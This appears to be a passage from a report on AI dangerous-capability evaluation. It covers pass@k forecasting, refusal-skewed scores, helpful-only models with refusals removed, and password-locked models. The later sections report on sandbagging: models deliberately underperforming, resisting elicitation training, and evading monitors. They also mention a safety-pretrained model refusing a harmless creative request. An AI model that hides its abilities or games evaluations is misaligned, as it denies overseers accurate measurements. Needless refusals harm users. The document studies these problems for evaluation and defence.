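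The correlations are weak partly because the chosen problems had success rates between zero and 10%, which leaves little variation. But evaluators usually sample a base model to find successes this rare. Duan also leaves out problems the starting checkpoint never solved, so the study can't show whether anything predicts which of those problems the model will solve after training.

An existing trained checkpoint predicted the improvements in another training run better than measurements of the starting checkpoint did. For runs starting from Qwen2.5-Math, the improvements in one run had an average correlation of 0.34 with those in an unrelated run, compared with 0.17 for the best measurement of the starting checkpoint. For the distilled model, the figures were 0.52 and 0.36. The trained checkpoint has to come from the same starting point, because improvements on the two starting checkpoints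 correlated at only 0.25.

One-attempt scores can mislead developers who are choosing which fine-tuned checkpoint to train further. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that a high score after SFT doesn't reliably lead to a high score after reinforcement learning. It recommends comparing candidates by pass@k at a large k instead.

### Where the forecast breaks down

Power sampling produces a single answer, so unlike pass@k, it doesn't need a checker. Karan and Du tried it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges answers to everyday requests against those of GPT-4 Turbo. Qwen2.5-7B won 8.6% of comparisons with power sampling, 7.1% with ordinary sampling and 7.6% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. That training wasn't meant to improve everyday answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much suitable post-training could add. Probability is also a poor substitute for correctness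 on subjects where most of the text online is wrong. Experts would have to grade samples of a laboratory procedure, and they could grade only enough to find fairly common successes.

On long tasks, a base model may never succeed at all, leaving nothing to extrapolate from. GPT-4's base version completed only 5% of METR's agent tasks. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The researchers could measure its single decisions, but it didn't play whole games reliably enough for reinforcement learning. Their main experiments suggest that when successes are barely common enough for training to work, the outcome depends on luck, so a single run can mislead in either direction.

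Training may still succeed when a base model scores zero, since a modest number of worked solutions may be enough to get reinforcement learning started, as in Qu's experiments. For long tasks, tests of the component skills therefore predict the results of training better than repeated failures on the whole task.

Yang could not reliably extrapolate pass@k, so a forecast should also keep to the number of attempts made. On Zhang and colleagues' AIME problems, the base model's score rose from 43.3% at 64 attempts to 52.5% at 128 and 61.6% at 256. The score was still rising by about nine points with each doubling, so the data don't show where it would level off. Lucky guesses may account for some of the rise.

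The trained model also scored 61.4% at 256 attempts, but its token choices were probably more useful than one could tell from that score alone, so training may have added more than reliability. Zhang and colleagues tested a combination of the two models. The base model wrote most of each answer, but the program used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices of token differed, which was about 4% of the time. The combination solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, and its lead over the base model narrowly missed significance.

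Many base models are pretrained on the kind of data that developers use in post-training. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the pretraining text was 20% mathematics and included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. Qwen3-4B-Base sometimes answered by continuing a chat template, so its training data probably included chats. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to measure what that particular model can do, but it may make base models look easier to prompt, and quicker to improve under reinforcement learning, than a model trained on web text alone. Most of the evidence on whether base scores predict post-training results comes from Qwen models, so an evaluator should check the relationship on another developer's earlier models before relying on it for that developer's next one.

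## How refusals and deliberate underperformance distort the estimate

An automatic checker usually scores a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt, so a model that refuses some test tasks looks less capable than it is. The size of the error, and whether more sampling can reduce it, depends on which attempts the model refuses.

### Random and fixed refusals

Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of its attempts at every task when it complies, and it refuses 70% of all attempts. If it refuses at random, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. Ten attempts solve a task with probability 1 − 0.88^10, about 0.72, compared with 0.99 for a model that never refuses. If it refuses the same 70% of tasks every time, pass@1 is still 0.12, but pass@k never exceeds 0.30. The table adds a case between the two, in which the model refuses 70% of the tasks on 99% of attempts and never refuses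 the rest:

| Pattern of refusals | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% of attempts, at random | 0.12 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% of tasks, 99% of the time | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 70% of tasks, every time | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A one-attempt test can't distinguish the three models that refuse. When refusals are random, the model can still do as well as it would have without them, but it needs 40 attempts instead of 10. Fixed refusals limit the score no matter how many attempts the model gets.

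Mode collapse also makes some solutions rare, and more attempts help there too if the model still occasionally tries the neglected strategy. But a model that has lost a strategy gives wrong answers, which look like inability, whereas an outright refusal is easy to recognise. If a model refuses a task 100 times out of 100, the evaluator at least knows that the test hasn't measured its ability on that task.

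Real refusals seem to be closer to fixed than to random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and another model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, only 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. The models refused between 79% and 93% of the time, so they must have refused most of the other prompts all 20 times. They could still comply with those prompts on rare occasions, because a model that complies once in a hundred attempts will refuse 20 times in a row about 82% of the time.

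The consistency of answers also varied by subject. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By this standard, 89% of the requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Extra attempts that help on one subject may therefore not help on another.

Raising the temperature recovers some refused tasks. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, sampling ten answers to each prompt a model had refused when it always chose the most likely token. At a temperature of 1.0, between about 94% and 99.7% of the answers were still refusals. At 2.0, with a sampler that cuts off the least likely tokens, an average of about 92% were still refusals. But between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at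 least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal.

If the remaining 8% of answers had been spread evenly over the refused prompts, about 57% of those prompts would have had at least one answer in ten samples. The figures are lower, which suggests that compliance is concentrated on certain prompts, although part of the difference arises because some of that 8% was incoherent text. A coherent answer may also be wrong. Howard and colleagues stopped each answer after 128 tokens, too few to show whether the model could have finished a difficult task.

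### Why leaving out refused tasks gives a biased score

Many testers leave refused tasks out of the average. This can bias the estimate, because the model refuses tasks that sound dangerous, and its ability on those may be very different from its ability on the rest.

Imagine a test with 60 harmless-sounding tasks and 40 dangerous-sounding ones. The model attempts all 60 of the harmless-sounding tasks and solves 70% of them, but it refuses 30 of the other 40. The effect of dropping those 30 depends on how well the model would have done on the dangerous-sounding tasks:

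| Success rate on dangerous-sounding tasks if the model complied | Score without refusals | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 44% | 63% |
| 90% | 78% | 51% | 73% |

Leaving out refusals makes the score too high in the first row and too low in the second. The second case may be more common than it seems, because a model sometimes needs expertise to see that a request is dangerous. If a question mentions only an obscure chemical, a model that knows the chemical is a precursor to a nerve agent may refuse, while a model that doesn't know this tries to answer. Leaving out refusals would then remove the questions the model knows most about.

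It is safer to calculate the score twice, counting refusals first as failures and then as successes. This gives a range of 44% to 74% in the first row and 51% to 81% in the second, and both ranges contain the right figure. In OpenAI's novice-level biology test of GPT-6 Astra, the two scores were 27 points apart and fell on either side of the threshold. OpenAI was right to use the higher score for a safety decision, but a range that wide hardly narrows down what the model can do.

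*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals can be spread unevenly across models and prompts, though it tested for bias, not ability. The study collected 720 answers from three small models to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1 8B. In one of the two datasets, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Any audit that dropped the refusals would have missed this difference.

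Even counting refusals can go wrong. In the other dataset, 20 of Llama's 91 refusals contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe. A search for the straight version would have found only 71, and the ratio of refusals between the two nationalities would have come out as 1.15 instead of 1.76. In a capability test, those 20 refusals would have counted as failed attempts and gone into the average. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing refusal rates for each group beside the scores. The equivalent for a capability test is a refusal count for each task.

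### Partial and evasive answers

Sometimes a model avoids a task without refusing it. A model asked how to grow a virus might explain what a cell culture is, add a safety warning and leave out every temperature and quantity. A search for refusal phrases would count this answer as an attempt, and the checker would mark it wrong.

Correcting for refusals doesn't remove the error from evasive answers, which are still scored as failures. Suppose a model refuses 20% of attempts, gives an evasive answer to another 20%, and makes a real effort on the remaining 60%, succeeding on 40% of those. Its overall score is 24%. Leaving out the refusals raises that to 30%, which is ten points below what the model achieves when it tries. Scoring refusals first as failures and then as successes gives a range of 24% to 44%, which contains the correct 40%. But if the model refused 10% of attempts and evaded 30%,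 the range would be 24% to 34%, and 40% would lie above it.

Evasive partial answers are common enough to matter. In Larsen's main analysis, 83.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were classified as refusals, and the model gave nearly twice as many partial answers (10.9%) as compliant ones (5.9%). Models also differ in how they avoid requests. Gemma 3 12B refused less often than Qwen 3 8B (78.5% against 92.5%) but gave more than twice as many partial answers (14.4% against 6.5%). Comparing refusals alone would overstate how much more willing Gemma was to help.

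The categories are hard to apply consistently. Two judge models in Larsen's study agreed on 89.1% of answers, but most answers were plain refusals, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer and then comply. That seems sensible for capability tests too, since a model may give a good answer after its disclaimer.

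### Refusals in base models

Testing a base model reduces refusals but often doesn't eliminate them. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests. The researchers identified refusals by their opening words, so they may have missed some that began in less conventional ways.

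Base models may have learned to refuse from ordinary text, since people refuse requests there too. Pretraining text now also includes many conversations in which chatbots refuse requests, and these may contribute. But Meta's first LLaMA, one of the three models, refused about half of the requests even though it learned from web pages collected before the release of ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike those of a chat model.

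Refusal rates vary widely among newer base models. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a Ministral base model refused 29.5% of 200 direct harmful requests, a LLaMA one 47.5% and a Qwen one 97.5%. Later instruction and safety training raised all three rates. The paper suggests that developers may now filter pretraining data for safety or add examples of safe behaviour to it. Switching to the Qwen base checkpoint to avoid refusals would gain an evaluator almost nothing on direct requests.

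Developers can teach safe behaviour during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models whose pretraining included reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, the best of these completed harmful text 1.01% of the time on one test, compared with 9.89% for an ordinary model. SafeLM, another model with safety-focused pretraining, refused harmless requests. For example, it declined to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that this would be inappropriate.

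A base model's refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt. The 2024 researchers later tested Pythia, an older 12-billion-parameter base model trained on a public collection of text. Given only the question, it refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were claims not to understand the question. Refusals matter little in the mathematics experiments with base models, but on dangerous tasks an evaluator needs to count the base checkpoint's refusals as well.

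### The gap between safety-trained and helpful-only versions

Helpful-only models let evaluators measure how much capability refusals hide. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with versions that had most of their refusals removed. They measured knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, taking as the answer whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability, so refusals couldn't affect the score. They measured compliance separately, with open-ended requests about biological weapons. They then multiplied the two scores to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities".

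Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals barely changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified versions complied with up to 95%. The measure combining accuracy and compliance therefore stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, but it rose with model size once the refusals were removed. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception because even its original version complied much more often than the others. Tests of only the original models would have shown almost no increase in danger with size, even though knowledge increased steadily.

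The combined measure is crude. A model that guessed blindly among four options and complied with every request would score 0.25 while knowing nothing. If models guess whenever they don't know, 55% accuracy means knowing about 40% of the answers, and 85% means knowing about 80%. On that assumption, knowledge doubled between the smallest and largest models, so raw accuracy understates how much the gap grew. But Dombrowski and colleagues note that the measure could be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than at picking the right option. A model can recognise the name of a technique without being able to explain how to carry it out.

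Removing refusals can also damage a model. The researchers asked the original and modified versions 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model rate the answers. Versions fine-tuned to stop refusing typically scored 10 to 30 points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. A second method of removing refusals left quality almost unchanged. The multiple-choice scores did not show this damage because choosing a letter barely tests a model's writing.

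A helpful-only checkpoint can therefore have a lower ceiling than the model it came from, even though it attempts more tasks. This may also be why fine-tuning raised open-ended chemistry accuracy for only one of the five Llama models in FAR.AI's earlier tests. A tester can check for this loss by giving both versions harmless tasks of the same form as the dangerous ones, such as planning an ordinary laboratory procedure. If the helpful-only version does worse on those, its score on the dangerous tasks is probably too low.

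### What password-locked models showed

A model may hide an ability without refusing anything, and then nobody knows what its score should have been. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately training models to hide abilities. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by further training without the password. Because they could get the true score by using the password, they could measure how much of the ability each method failed to recover.

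On programming and mathematics, training on a single good worked answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject also tended to recover performance on others, even when each had its own password.

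However, the demonstrations had to come from a subject in which the model was underperforming. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on a subject where its abilities weren't locked, they recovered much less of its hidden capability. An evaluator who suspects a model of underperforming on virology therefore can't rely on good examples of ordinary programming to correct the underperformance.

Recovery also fell short in several other cases:

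- On explaining mistakes in code, reference answers never brought the model up to its score with the password. The hidden skill had come from training that produced better explanations than the references, so imitating the references couldn't fully restore it.
- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised performance above Llama 7B's own level but often left it far below the true ceiling, however many the researchers used.
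- Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers recovered most of the ability on programming and code explanations. On mathematics it did poorly, because the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never found a right answer to reward.

Weak demonstrations are most likely to be a problem with very capable models, because even human experts, like Llama 7B, may be less capable than the model being tested.

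These results probably make hidden abilities look easier to recover than they would be in practice. The researchers had trained the hidden skills directly, so they were easy to bring out. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The main experiments also used models that did not reason at length in writing and had no strategy for resisting further training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities, although fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered those abilities.

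### Evidence of sandbagging in current models

Researchers train password-locked models to underperform. Sandbagging is a worry because a model might conclude, without such training, that a low score is in its interest. Researchers now have good evidence that models can underperform on purpose, but much less that they do so without encouragement.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that measured models' normal accuracy on MMLU and then prompted them to aim for particular lower scores. Several closed models underperformed markedly. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to these prompts, as one would expect, since aiming for a score means following an instruction.

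Deliberate underperformance is getting harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team built models that underperformed and another tried to tell them apart from ordinary ones. The researchers thought models of the time would probably not escape basic monitoring. Less than a year later, OpenAI's test of Astra showed that a monitor can miss most of the questions a model fails on purpose.

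Anthropic's check of Claude Opus 4.6 found no explicit sandbagging, but this is only mildly reassuring. The check covered one family of checkpoints, and it would miss a model that sandbagged without writing down its intention. The Astra result gives more reason to worry about that gap.

Researchers can test for sandbagging without knowing a model's true ability by changing only what they tell it about the test. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes giving a model harmless tasks twice, once on their own and once with a note that presents them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The comparison uses only tasks the model got right without the note. Anyone copying this design should also repeat the version without the note, because scores on tasks selected this way can drop even without sandbagging. If a model gets each task right 80% of the time and never sandbags, it will still miss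 about 20% of the selected tasks on its second try.

Repeated sampling can expose sandbagging under some conditions. If a model deliberately fails half of its attempts at random, ten attempts will usually include several honest ones. If it always fails the same tasks, more attempts won't help, and the same is true of fixed refusals. The tasks also need answers that are hard to guess. On a question with four options, ten random guesses have a 94% chance of including the right answer, so a model that hid the answer would look much the same as one that didn't know it.
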